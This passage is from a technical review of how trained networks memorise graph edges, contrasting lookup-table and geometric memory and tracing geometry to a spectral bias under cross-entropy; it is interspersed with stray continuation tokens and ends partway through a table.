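The loss alone does not determine that order, though. The single-layer network in the first table had the same loss and learned both modes together. Learning them one after another requires a second layer, small starting weights and gradient descent, so the order is an effect of the training dynamics. But in the noisy runs the two forms do not fit equally well, so the order does not yet show a preference among equally good fits.

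The runs without noise are a better test because the factored and joint forms make identical predictions there. The wide transformers were large enough to represent either form, but they still used the factored one. It may have persisted because it was learned first, as happened in the table with a missing entry. Once the factored form predicts as well as possible, almost no gradient is left to build anything else.

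The architecture and the loss could instead explain the factored form. For independent processes, the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. Softmax takes logarithms of probabilities as input, and the transformer computes these with a linear map from its last layer. All 432 logits therefore need at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 directions, close to the number Shai and colleagues observed. The transformer would have to convert a joint representation from products into sums before the linear map could use it. The factored form may therefore be easier for a transformer to use, whichever path training takes.

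An experiment could separate these explanations by starting a wide transformer from a joint representation that already predicts well and continuing training without weight decay. If the transformer kept that representation, the usual result would depend on the path from small random weights. If it moved to the factored form, the path could not be the whole reason. Shai and colleagues did not run this experiment, since all their networks started from random weights. In the closest experiment, Lampinen and colleagues changed the training order and found that the final representation did depend on the path.

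## Structured memory of facts that contain no redundancy

A list of arbitrary facts lacks the regularity of the process that Shai and colleagues' transformers had to learn. Knowing the capital of Peru does not help predict the capital of Norway, so researchers usually expect a network to store such facts one by one, as in a lookup table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained networks to memorise the edges of graphs, which are facts of this kind, and found orderly embeddings anyway. Neyshabur, Zhang and their colleagues had argued that regularisers cannot explain why networks generalise, but left an implicit preference as a candidate. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the familiar implicit preferences cannot explain the orderly embeddings of memorised facts either.

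### A lookup table and an atlas

In a summary for ICML 2026, Noroozizadeh and colleagues use the example of which countries border each other. A lookup table lists each country's neighbours, while an atlas gives each country a location. In either case, the network receives a node u, with embedding Φ(u), and computes a score, or logit, f(u)[v] for each possible neighbour v.

In its simplest form, an *associative memory* computes

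f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W is the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all edges (u, v)

The embeddings are arbitrary and nearly perpendicular to one another. They serve only as keys, and the matrix W holds the facts. A *geometric memory* needs no such matrix:

f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

In a structured memory, the positions of the embeddings encode the facts. The score for two nodes reflects how close they are in the graph, even if they never appeared together in training.

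Take a ring of six nodes, A to F, in which each node is joined to the next and F is joined to A. For the lookup table, give every node its own axis. W is then the ring's adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 everywhere else. For the atlas, place the nodes 60 degrees apart on a circle of radius one, so that the score is the cosine of the angle between two nodes. Given A, the scores are:

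| Candidate | Steps from A | Lookup table | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or F | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C or E | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| A itself | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The lookup table gives C and D the same score, although D is farther away. The circle ranks them by distance, which no training example specified.

The circle also gives A the highest score, although A is not its own neighbour. A network with a middle layer can correct this. It adds a direction along which the nodes alternate between +1 and −1, and subtracts half the product of the two nodes' values from each score. The neighbours then score 1, A scores 0.5, D scores −0.5 and C scores −1. This puts the neighbours first, but D now outranks C, which is closer to A. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found similar alternating patterns in networks with a middle layer or untied embeddings. They still call the embeddings geometric, because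 a probe (a simple readout fitted to them) can recover the distances. This wider definition makes the claim harder to test, since the scores no longer have to follow distance.

### Finding the first step of a path

The main experiment uses a *path-star* graph, in which many paths of equal length leave a central root and never meet. The network receives the last node of a path and must output the whole path, starting from the root. The first step is the hard part, because each later node follows from the one before.

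*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) introduced this task as a hard case for language models. In that version, every prompt lists the edges of a new graph. A GPT-2 Large model trained to predict only the first step did about as well as guessing. It was right 50.2% of the time with two paths, 18.9% with five, 10.4% with ten and 4.5% with twenty.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues used one fixed graph and made the network store it in its weights. In some training examples, the network had to predict a node adjacent to a given one, and these examples covered every edge in both directions. In others, it had to produce the route to the given end of a path, but these covered only 75% of the paths. They tested the network on the remaining 25%, whose edges it had seen only one at a time. The main network was a twelve-layer transformer, usually 384 dimensions wide.

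One graph had 50,001 nodes, arranged in 10,000 six-node paths from a shared root. A random guess at the first step would be right about once in 10,000 tries. On graphs of up to about this size, both the transformer and Mamba, a sequence model without attention, predicted the first step of unseen paths with accuracy as high as 100%.

The network could learn the first step of the route without being trained on the later ones, because its accuracy on the first step stayed high when Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the later steps from the training loss. When the later steps were included, the network learned the steps in no particular order. It should have learned the last steps first if it had been working backwards from the end of the route.

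The result partly extends to harder graphs. When every node after the root split into two branches, the transformer still found unseen routes more often than chance. It did much worse when the training and test routes came from separate branches of the root than when they could share their early steps.

### Why a lookup table makes the task hard

Suppose a path runs from the root through a, b and c to d. Given d, the network must output a. A lookup table returns only the neighbours of one node, so the network would have to look up c from d, then b from c, then a from b, without outputting the intermediate answers.

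A network might be able to represent this chain of lookups but not learn it. Training on the first step checks only the final answer, so a network that gets two of the three lookups right may have no lower loss than one that gets them all wrong. If each of six steps had ten candidate operations, there would be a million combinations and almost no gradient towards the right one. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore expect the difficulty to grow exponentially with the length of the path. Unlike this experiment, earlier ones that succeeded at similar tasks used only two steps or made learning easier by varying the path lengths, training on the intermediate steps, or letting training and test paths overlap.

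The network doesn't need the chain if all the nodes on a path have embeddings close to one another. The first step is then the root's neighbour whose embedding best matches that of d. The network can learn this rule on 75% of the paths and apply it to the rest. The trained embeddings were arranged this way, with the last node of a path closer to the first node of its own path than to those of other paths.

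Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested whether a lookup table would fail by freezing the transformer's embeddings and training everything else. After 50,000 passes through the data, the transformer had not learned to find paths. This supports their explanation, but the test would be stronger with a check that the network had memorised the edges, since it could not find paths without them. Also, no one has proved that this task is hard for a lookup table. Most results show only that some task in a large family is hard to learn.

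### Training on edges alone

The route examples could have produced the geometry, since an orderly arrangement makes routes easier to predict. The test paths had no route examples, but the network might have learned to arrange the training paths and then extended that arrangement to the test paths.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the route examples and trained only on edges. The first step and last node of each path still had similar embeddings. The effect was stronger in Mamba than in the transformer. They also trained small networks on the edges of four small graphs: a path-star with four paths, a four-by-four grid, a ring of 15 nodes and an irregular graph in two pieces. These networks also formed geometries, though Reddy and colleagues found none for rings that their transformers had memorised perfectly.

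Embeddings can encode a graph's edges without encoding its larger shape. In the six-node ring, we could give each edge its own axis and each node a 1 on the axes of its two edges. Neighbours would have similar embeddings, but A would be perpendicular to C, D and E. Noroozizadeh and colleagues looked for similarity that keeps changing beyond the immediate neighbours. On the 15-node ring, the similarity between the transformer's embeddings fell gradually as nodes got farther apart around the ring. This is better evidence of global structure than their three-dimensional pictures, because they made most of those with UMAP, which can itself introduce global structure.

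They also took a network trained only on the edges of a large path-star and trained it further on the first steps of some paths. Its accuracy on unseen paths was briefly high, then fell. The peak suggests that training on the edges had already produced a useful arrangement. This is weaker evidence than the similarities, because the further training included information about routes and because the reported accuracy comes from the best moment of the run.

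The large graphs also contained some redundancy, because every edge appeared in both directions and half of the examples were therefore predictable from the other half. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues provided only edges pointing away from the root, the transformer struggled to produce routes in either direction. With only edges pointing towards the root, it could often trace a path back to the root but could not produce the route from the root. Language models have a related weakness, the *reversal curse*: a model that learns to recall v from u often cannot recall u from v. Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not know whether leaving out the reverse edges damages the geometry or only the network's ability to use it. On the small graphs, a transformer formed a geometry from edges in a single direction, so this redundancy is not always necessary for a geometry to form.

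### Room for a lookup table

For the small graphs, Noroozizadeh and colleagues showed directly that a lookup table fits in the network, so the network did not have to use geometry. They froze random embeddings and trained only the middle layer, which memorised every edge. In their linear network, the result had to be a lookup table because the embeddings could not move. When they trained the embeddings too, the same architecture learned a geometry.

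For the large graphs, they relied on a theoretical estimate of capacity. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that an associative memory with random embeddings can store about as many facts as it has weights, up to logarithmic factors. A 384-by-384 matrix has 147,456 weights, somewhat more than the 100,000 directed edges in the 50,001-node graph.

The logarithmic factors are large, however. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) gives the earlier paper's condition for the simplest kind of memory, which requires the squared width to be much larger than n(log n)⁴, where n is the number of facts. For 50,000 facts and natural logarithms, n(log n)⁴ is about 685 million. A lookup table could still fit the large graphs without meeting this condition, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and twelve layers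 contain many matrices of this size. But the capacity result does not guarantee that it would fit.

The transformer's embedding layer was also narrow, with 384 dimensions for 50,001 nodes, so the embeddings could not all be perpendicular. The location of the free weights may matter as much as their number. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* constructs a transformer that stores R facts about each of N subjects, with an embedding width and a middle-layer width that grow only in proportion to R log N. It has about as many parameters as a lookup table, but stores most of the information in the embeddings. A shortage of room in the middle layers could therefore favour geometry even when the whole network has enough room for a lookup table. This could explain the results on the large graphs, but not those on the small ones.

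### Switching off the regularisers

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested weight decay and dropout by training a linear network with one middle layer on the 15-node ring for 10,000 steps under different settings. The network's embeddings had 512 dimensions, far more than 15 nodes need, so there was no bottleneck.

They measured the result with a *geometric margin*, the smallest gap, over all nodes, between the score of a neighbour and the score of a non-neighbour. To compute the scores, they simplified the trained middle layer so that it could only rescale each main direction of the embeddings, not mix directions. If the margin is positive, the arrangement of the embeddings is enough to identify every neighbour. A negative margin is less conclusive, because a different rescaling might have worked.

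| Starting size of embeddings | Learning rate | Regulariser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | None | Geometry, with a margin of 7.87 |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | None | Weaker geometry |
| 1 | 0.0001 | None | Lookup table, with a margin of −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.1 | None | More geometric |
| 1 | 0.0001 | Weight decay of 10 | More geometric, with zigzags |
| 1 | 0.001 | Dropout of 0.4 | More geometric, with zigzags |

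The starting size is the standard deviation of the random numbers that fill the embeddings before training.

The first row shows that geometry can form without a regulariser or a bottleneck. But the third and fifth rows differ only in weight decay, which moved the network from a lookup table towards geometry. As in the two-weight model, the effect of weight decay depends on the starting point, though a decay of 10 is very strong.

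The same table shows that the network does not always learn a geometric representation. With large initial embeddings, a low learning rate and no regulariser, it kept its random keys and stored the ring in the middle layer. As in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, large starting weights influenced the final representation. This leaves the question of why the network learns a geometric representation from the small starting weights that people normally use.

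The regulariser-free runs were also much smaller than the main experiment. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the large path-star transformers without dropout but with a weight decay of 0.01. They showed that explicit pressures are unnecessary on a 15-node ring. This makes it plausible that such pressures are also unnecessary on a 50,000-node graph, but does not establish it.

### Two steps against two hundred

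Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that gradient descent reaches a lookup table sooner than a geometry, at least in wide networks. This counts against another possibility, that gradient descent reaches a geometry first and then changes it little.

A single gradient descent step can build the lookup table. Suppose the embeddings are frozen, W starts at zero, and the loss is minus the sum of the scores on all the edges. Each score is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), so its gradient with respect to W is Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ. One step therefore sets W to the learning rate times the sum of these products, which is the lookup table in the definition. The table works well if the random embeddings are nearly perpendicular, as they are when the network is wide.

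Cross-entropy has a more complicated gradient, but the result was similar. With frozen embeddings 512 wide and a learning rate of 0.1, the network gave every node's neighbours the top scores within two steps on all four small graphs. With unfrozen embeddings, a geometry took 100 to 200 steps to appear. Arpit and colleagues found the opposite order in image classification, where memorisation came last. This difference makes sense because each symbol starts with a vector nearly perpendicular to the others, whereas images overlap from the start.

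Different learning rates weaken the comparison. The lookup table formed in two steps at a rate of 0.1, but no geometry formed at that rate. The geometry took about 200 steps at both 0.01 and 0.001. Under plain gradient descent, the fair measure is steps times learning rate, which gives 0.2 for the lookup table and about 2 or 0.2 for the geometry. By that measure, the lookup table's advantage is about tenfold when the geometry is learned at 0.01 and disappears at 0.001.

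When Noroozizadeh and colleagues reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions, the frozen network needed roughly 500 steps to memorise the small path-star and the grid. The two-step lookup table therefore also depends on embeddings wide enough to be nearly perpendicular, and the large transformers' embeddings were not that wide.

With the embeddings frozen, the experiment measures how fast a lookup table forms when nothing else can change. It does not show that an ordinary network builds a lookup table first and then replaces it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues do cite other experiments in which transformers fit individual facts long before they could combine them, and interpret these as a geometric representation replacing a lookup table. Even if a lookup table does form first, it would not predict the final state, because under cross-entropy the weights can keep changing after every answer is right.

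### Counting the cost of a ring

Gradient descent might instead be biased toward the more compact memory, even if it takes longer to find. In ordinary classification, a simple rule can be far shorter than a list of examples. If a straight line separates two classes, the description of the line stays about the same length as the dataset grows, while the list gets longer. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that arbitrary edges can't be compressed to a comparable degree.

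For the ring of 15 nodes, a lookup table can store one neighbour per node. Naming one of 15 nodes takes log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits, so the 15 edges take about 59 bits, or 117 if the table stores both directions. An atlas needs two coordinates per node. Noroozizadeh and colleagues allow half as many positions along each axis as there are nodes, so each coordinate takes log₂ 7.5, or about 2.9 bits, and all 30 take about 87 bits.

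| Measure | Lookup table, one direction | Lookup table, both directions | Geometry, tied embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 59 | 117 | 87 |
| Total squared weight | 15 | 30 | At least 15 |

The geometry takes more bits than a lookup table for one direction and fewer than a lookup table for both. In the second row, every neighbour must outscore every non-neighbour by at least one. The lookup table can do this with a 1 for each directed edge, so it needs a squared size of at most 30. Noroozizadeh and colleagues estimate that each embedding in the geometry must have a length of at least about one, so the geometry's squared size is at least 15. The lookup table's squared size is therefore at most twice that of any geometry.

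A perfect circle is well above this lower bound. Neighbours on a 15-node circle are 24 degrees apart (cosine 0.914), and the next nodes are 48 degrees apart (cosine 0.669). To scale the difference between these cosines up to a gap of one, the squared radius must be about 4.1, which makes the total squared weight about 61. This is twice the total for the lookup table for both directions, even if we ignore the high score that each node gives itself. On this measure, a preference for small weights would favour the lookup table over a flat circle.

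A lookup table generally grows with the number of edges, while a geometry grows with the number of nodes times the number of dimensions. A path-star has almost as many edges as nodes, so the two sizes are again similar. With 10,000 paths of six nodes, the estimates by Noroozizadeh and colleagues come to about 16 bits per node for a one-way lookup table and 34 for a geometry, ignoring constant factors. In a dense graph, with perhaps a hundred edges per node, a geometry could need far fewer bits than a lookup table. Their argument therefore applies only to sparse graphs.

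The count also leaves out the lookup table's keys, which are weights too in a real network. If each key had length one, the squared size of the two-way lookup table for the ring would rise from 30 to 45. That is still the same order of magnitude, but the original claim of a factor of at most two no longer holds when the whole network is counted.

Two memories with similar bit counts and weights might still differ in some other way that affects training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that the difference could be in *flatness*, which is high when small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, or in a norm other than the total squared weight. Braun and colleagues' result on noise in the weights suggests that flatness can affect representations, but flatness does not always distinguish a lookup table from a more structured solution. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*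 (2026) constructs two networks that fit the same data, one with a separate neuron for each training example and one that follows the underlying rule. The two networks are equally flat, but their weights differ in size. Nobody has yet shown which measure, if any, distinguishes the two memories of a graph.

### No missing entries

Factorised networks have an implicit bias toward low rank or a low nuclear norm, which can fill in missing entries, as it did in the two-by-two table. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used this bias to explain how language models connect facts.

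A small attention-only transformer was trained on facts about 80 invented people. Each person was assigned one of 20 cities, and each city was paired with one language. The training data included everyone's city but the language of only one person in four. With separate output and value matrices, the network correctly predicted the other people's languages. With a single matrix in place of their product, it fitted the training facts just as well but failed to predict the missing languages.

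The two versions can compute the same functions, so Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient descent. With two matrices, training favours a low nuclear norm of their product, which raises the scores of the correct missing answers above the alternatives. They prove that if every training answer outscores the alternatives by at least one, the correct missing answers do so by at least √(1/3), about 0.58. With one matrix, training favours a small sum of squared entries, which leaves the untrained entries at zero and all the candidate languages tied.

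Noroozizadeh and colleagues reply that memorising edges is not just another case of matrix completion. Training covers the neighbours of every node, and cross-entropy lowers the scores of all non-neighbours, so no entry of the adjacency matrix is left for the network to infer. The preference for low nuclear norm explains how a network fills in missing entries, but here a geometry forms even though none are missing.

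But a complete list of edges does not determine the scores. In the six-node ring, A's neighbours must score higher than C and D, but C and D need not have equal scores. A lookup table gives both zero, while the circle gives D a lower score than C. Both can fit the edges, so an implicit preference could still determine which one the network learns. Noroozizadeh and colleagues concede that a low nuclear norm might matter for this reason, though they think the connection is less obvious than it seems.

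Even fixed scores would not determine the embeddings, as the matrix Q showed for two-layer linear networks. In those networks, a small, balanced initialisation can lead training to a structured representation. Factorisation might produce geometry in the same way here, although the absence of missing entries rules out the simplest way it could do so. The effect of initialisation size on the 15-node ring is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

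Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not yet know why a trained network learns a geometry when a lookup table would also fit the data, is about as compact and can be easier to find. They have a partial explanation only for a two-layer network with tied embeddings, which cannot store an ordinary lookup table. In that network, they trace the geometry to a spectral bias that arises under cross-entropy.

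## How cross-entropy can produce geometry without a regulariser

Noroozizadeh and colleagues can partly explain the geometry of one network, which has no middle layer. It is a single table of embeddings, V, with one row per node, and its scores are the inner products of those rows, VVᵀ. An untied version has separate input and output tables, E and U, and its scores are EUᵀ. The tied version, trained on the edges of a graph, is a one-step form of Node2Vec, a common method for turning a graph's nodes into vectors. Its embeddings tend to line up with a few leading eigenvectors of the graph, and this tendency is the spectral bias.

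### The waves of a ring

Take the ring of six nodes, A to F, again. Let T be the table of target probabilities, which gives each node's two neighbours a probability of ½ and every other node 0. Multiplying a list of six numbers by T replaces each node's number with the average of its neighbours' numbers. The eigenvectors are the lists that this averaging only rescales. Because the ring looks the same from every node, they are waves, like those of the months:

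| Wave | Values at A to F | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| One cycle | 1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½ | ½ |
| Two cycles | 1, −½, −½, 1, −½, −½ | −½ |
| Alternating | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 |

The one-cycle and two-cycle waves each come as a pair, a cosine (shown here) and a sine. Using the one-cycle pair as coordinates places the nodes in order around a regular hexagon. This is a standard way to draw a graph, and *ICLR* (2025), a paper on in-context learning of representations, uses it to draw rings and grids.

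A high eigenvalue means that neighbours have similar values, so the leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the graph and show roughly where a node is. If a walker on the ring stays put half the time and otherwise moves to a random neighbour, each step multiplies the one-cycle waves by 0.75, the two-cycle waves by 0.25 and the alternating wave by 0. After four steps, the one-cycle waves keep 32% of their strength and the two-cycle waves 0.4%, so the walker's position gives almost no information about its starting point beyond roughly where on the ring it was. A network that keeps only the one-cycle waves therefore has scores that follow distance, even if it trained only on single edges.

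The walker's pauses matter here because without them the alternating wave, whose eigenvalue is −1, would never decay. That wave encodes only whether the number of steps so far is odd or even.

### Pressures in earlier theories

Several theories already predicted that networks like this would keep the leading eigenvectors, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that each included a pressure that could explain the result. Some assumed embeddings too narrow to hold the other eigenvectors, and others assumed a regulariser or training on multi-step walks. Theories based on squared error often relied on stopping training early, before the network had learned the weaker modes.

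Explicit pressures remain common in newer work. Choi, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models*, prove that both tied and untied networks can learn to predict well under cross-entropy from random starting weights, but their proofs assume weight decay and fewer dimensions than tokens. They measure only prediction quality, because different embeddings can produce the same predictions.

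Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed these pressures by training tied networks on the edges of their four small graphs for 2,000 steps, with no regulariser and 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes. The embeddings still contracted onto the leading non-constant eigenvectors, and for the ring and the grid they used only two dimensions. They were more concentrated on those eigenvectors than the eigenvalues alone would imply. The weights also did not grow without limit, unlike those of a linear classifier under cross-entropy, and training appeared to approach a point where the gradient was zero.

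### Six nodes by hand

If P is the table of softmax probabilities, gradient descent changes the tied embeddings at a rate proportional to

[(T − P) + (T − P)ᵀ]V

On the ring, T is symmetric. If the scores also depend only on the number of steps between nodes, P is symmetric too, and T and P share the same eigenvectors, which are waves around the ring. The gradient then multiplies each wave in the embeddings by twice the difference between its eigenvalues in T and P. A wave grows if its eigenvalue is larger in T than in P, and shrinks if it is smaller.

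When the weights are near zero, all the scores are close to zero and every probability is about 1/6. P then has eigenvalue 0 on every wave except the constant one. Of these non-constant waves, only the one-cycle waves have a positive eigenvalue in T, so only they grow, and the embeddings form a hexagon.

Let κ be the squared radius of this hexagon. The score of A with itself is κ, with B or F it is κ/2, with C or E it is −κ/2, and with D it is −κ. Writing y for exp(κ/2), the eigenvalue of P on the one-cycle waves is

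(y⁴ + y³ − y − 1) / (y⁴ + 2y³ + 2y + 1)

Growth stops when this equals the target of ½, which simplifies to y⁴ − 4y − 3 = 0. The only positive solution is y ≈ 1.784, so κ is about 1.16. The other waves are still shrinking at that point:

| Wave | T | P at the start | T − P at the start | P at the end | T − P at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One cycle | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
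| Two cycles | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.14 | −0.64 |
| Alternating | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.05 | −1.05 |

The constant wave neither grows nor shrinks, and it doesn't affect the probabilities because it adds the same amount to every score. Apart from this wave, the result is finite and two-dimensional at any width of two or more. No tied network, however wide, can achieve a better fit, because cross-entropy is convex in the scores and adding any of the missing waves would raise the loss.

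The hexagon stays finite because enlarging it would raise the score for repeating the input node fastest, and that node is never the right answer. At κ = 1.16, given A, the network assigns a probability of 39% to A itself, 22% each to B and F, 7% each to C and E, and 4% to D. The loss is 1.52. At κ = 4 it would be 2.24, which is worse than the 1.79 from guessing uniformly.

A perfect fit would have a loss of 0.69, and no tied network can come close to that. The inner product of two vectors cannot exceed the squared length of the longer one, so for at least one end of every edge, the network scores the node itself at least as highly as its neighbour. On the ring, these self-scores keep the solution finite, although Noroozizadeh and colleagues set them aside as a detail.

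### From large starting weights

Noroozizadeh and colleagues give an informal account for general graphs that starts from the opposite extreme, with long, nearly perpendicular embeddings. Each node then gives almost all its probability to itself, so P is close to the identity matrix. On the six-node ring, T − P then multiplies the one-cycle waves by −0.5, the two-cycle waves by −1.5 and the alternating wave by −2. All these waves shrink, but the one-cycle waves shrink slowest and stop when P matches the target. Training therefore approaches the same hexagon from a larger radius.

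This account assumes that the embeddings and the softmax table keep the graph's eigenvectors throughout training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed that this approximately holds but could not explain why. Symmetry explains it on a ring, but softmax does not preserve eigenvectors in general. In *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) had to construct a special starting point to keep the eigenvectors fixed in an untied network. Even then, the strengths of the modes affected one another, which does not happen under squared error.

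The account is also more complicated on less regular graphs, where the nearly constant eigenvector can have a growth rate slightly above zero. On a ring, the constant eigenvector's growth rate is exactly zero. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect that very long training on the less regular graphs would eventually make all the nodes alike, so some early stopping may be necessary after all. It would prevent this collapse, whereas in the squared-error theories it keeps out the weaker eigenvectors.

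### What cross-entropy adds to the tie

On six nodes, tying the embeddings would produce the hexagon even without cross-entropy. A tied network trained with squared error to reproduce the adjacency matrix would keep only the constant and one-cycle waves, because the other waves have negative eigenvalues, which tied embeddings cannot reproduce.

The effect of cross-entropy appears on longer rings. A ring of 15 nodes has three pairs of non-constant waves with positive eigenvalues: 0.91 for one cycle, 0.67 for two and 0.31 for three. Squared error would keep all three. Under cross-entropy, all three start growing from tiny weights, but the one-cycle pair grows fastest and eventually forms a circle with κ of about 6.1. At that size, P matches the target eigenvalue of 0.91 for one cycle and has eigenvalues of 0.70 for two cycles and 0.45 for three, even though the embeddings contain neither of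 those waves.

These extra eigenvalues come from the exponential in softmax. The scores around the circle follow a single cosine, but exponentiating them gives a sharper peak, which contains faster waves. The peak's two- and three-cycle waves are already larger than those in the targets, so any such waves left in the embeddings shrink. Cross-entropy therefore reduces the arrangement to two dimensions, whereas squared error would leave seven, including the constant.

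*How Cross-Entropy Shapes Representation Geometry*, a study of cycle graphs presented at ICML 2026, reports that tied embeddings converge to a finite rank-two solution that recovers the cycle when the targets give probability only to actual neighbours. The study calls the effect "neither surprising nor mysterious" and explains it by the best solutions under cross-entropy and the implicit bias of training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues had left open what a wide tied network converges to, and this result largely answers that question for rings.

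### Separate tables for input and output

An untied network can represent negative eigenvalues, so it can score every neighbour above the node itself. It can then keep lowering the loss towards 0.69 by scaling up its scores, so it has no finite best solution. In the cycle-graph study, the network's embeddings diverge along a maximum-margin direction, much as a linear classifier's weights do. The rank of this direction grows with the number of nodes.

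Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) describe a similar direction for language in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*. They look for the scores with the smallest nuclear norm that put every token seen after a context at least one above every token never seen after it. The solution depends on which tokens follow a context but not on how often they do. Their derivation adds weight decay and lets it shrink to zero, as a stand-in for long training without it. The predicted embeddings resembled those of a four-layer transformer trained on simple stories with a vocabulary of 104 tokens.

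For the six-node ring, the solution to this problem is the adjacency matrix with its average subtracted. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, use a table of this kind as an approximation in general, but here it is exact. It has rank five, and its strongest direction is the alternating wave. On longer rings, the proportions between the waves can differ from those in the target. If the two tables share each wave equally, the input vectors compare with the tied ones as follows:

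| Steps apart | Cosine similarity, tied | Cosine similarity, untied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.33 |

Neither the untied similarities nor the scores follow distance. A is exactly as similar to B as to D, and the scores match those of the lookup table up to a constant and a scale factor. The embeddings still contain the hexagon, but they also contain three other directions, and only a probe that picks out the one-cycle waves would recover it.

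The contrast is even sharper when each edge appears in only one direction, from A to B, B to C and so on back to A. The tied network's loss is unchanged for every set of embeddings, because the score for A and B is the same in either order and each node still appears once as an input. The tied network therefore learns the same hexagon from half the edges, though it cannot distinguish a node's successor from its predecessor. This may partly explain why Noroozizadeh and colleagues' small transformers, which were also tied, formed a geometry from one-way edges too.

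For an untied network, this is classification with one class per input, like the week in which each day is always followed by the next. The maximum-margin solution is again a simplex. Garrod and colleagues prove that, when the number of classes is a power of two, training from their special starting points reaches this solution without a regulariser. On this data, a ring appears in the tied network but not in the untied one, although both train on the same edges with the same loss.

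Label smoothing, a common technique that moves a little of the target probability from the right answers to all the options equally, changes both outcomes. With 10% smoothing on the six-node ring, each neighbour has a target of 0.467 and every other node, including the input itself, has a target of 0.017. An untied network can fit these targets exactly by scoring neighbours about 3.33 above the rest, so it no longer diverges. Its scores match the adjacency matrix up to an added constant and a scale factor, in line with the cycle-graph study's finding that smoothed untied embeddings recover the target's structure exactly up to scaling.

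According to the study, tied embeddings with smoothing approximate the part of the target with positive eigenvalues, which can take more than two dimensions. On the 15-node ring, 10% smoothing lowers the target for the one-cycle waves to 0.82, so the circle is smaller and its peak less sharp. The circle alone would give the two-cycle waves an eigenvalue of 0.48, below their new target of 0.60, so they would grow too. The two-dimensional result therefore depends on targets at or very near zero for the wrong answers.

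### Zigzags

The alternating wave explains the zigzags that Noroozizadeh and colleagues saw in some networks, where neighbours have very different embeddings and nodes two steps apart have similar ones. On the six-node ring, this wave gives A, C and E one value and B, D and F the opposite value. Its eigenvalue is negative because each node has the opposite value to its neighbours.

A middle layer can subtract this wave to lower each node's score for itself, as in the earlier example. An untied network can do the same by putting the wave in one table and its negative in the other.

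Zigzags appeared in networks with a middle layer, especially without weight decay. To test whether the need to suppress self-scores causes the zigzags, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed that need by adding an edge from each node to itself. On six nodes, this would change the alternating wave's eigenvalue from −1 to −1/3 and the one-cycle waves' eigenvalue from 1/2 to 2/3, so the hexagon would become the strongest non-constant pattern. In their 15-node network with a middle layer, the added edges made the arrangement much smoother and reduced its reliance on the zigzag directions.

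A zigzag encodes which of two groups a node belongs to, but not its distance from other nodes. It is not known how a zigzag might help a network reason.

### A missing competitor

The tied network has no middle layer in which to store an ordinary lookup table. It can imitate one only by giving each edge its own axis. On the six-node ring, the lowest loss for that arrangement is about 1.70, compared with 1.52 for the hexagon. The network learns the hexagon because it fits the data better, so the result does not show an implicit preference among equally good fits.

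In a network with a middle layer, both a lookup table and a geometry can bring the loss as close to 0.69 as we like. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their two-layer analysis does not show how the two would compete there. They conjecture that transformers have the same spectral bias, mixed with some lookup storage, since transformers' embeddings resemble the tied network's but are less orderly.

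Extra layers could strengthen the bias. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) finds that they push untied linear networks towards low-rank arrangements under cross-entropy, and that the simplex is no longer the only optimum. But that work studies classification with one correct class per input, not graphs. The cycles that Reddy and colleagues tested suggest that the bias may not be enough to produce a visible ring in transformers.

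## Does memorising alone produce geometry?

Reddy and colleagues trained small transformers to memorise graphs almost perfectly, then compared distances between the networks' internal vectors with distances in the graphs. For cycles and chains, the two sets of distances were almost unrelated. However, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found orderly embeddings in a small transformer that had memorised a cycle of 15 nodes. The two teams used different networks, data and measures, and some of these differences could explain the disagreement.

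### Memorised graphs without a map

Reddy and colleagues' main network had eight layers, a width of 128 and about 1.5 million weights. It received one node and had to predict a node that follows it in the graph. Each graph had 60 nodes, fewer than the network's width, so every node could have its own direction. They trained the network with AdamW, cross-entropy loss and a weight decay of 0.1 for 10,000 passes through the data. By the end, its top prediction was a correct successor at least 99.9% of the time.

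In the main runs, edges ran one way in cycles, chains and 3-regular graphs, in which every node has three edges, and both ways in small-world graphs. A small-world graph starts as a ring in which each node connects to the two nearest nodes on either side. About a fifth of the edges then move to random new endpoints, which creates shortcuts.

Reddy and colleagues compared the number of steps between each pair of nodes in the graph with the straight-line distance between the pair's vectors in the last layer. Their main measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two distances rank the pairs in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

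| Graph | Main runs | Main runs, input embeddings | Eight-step walks | All edges in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
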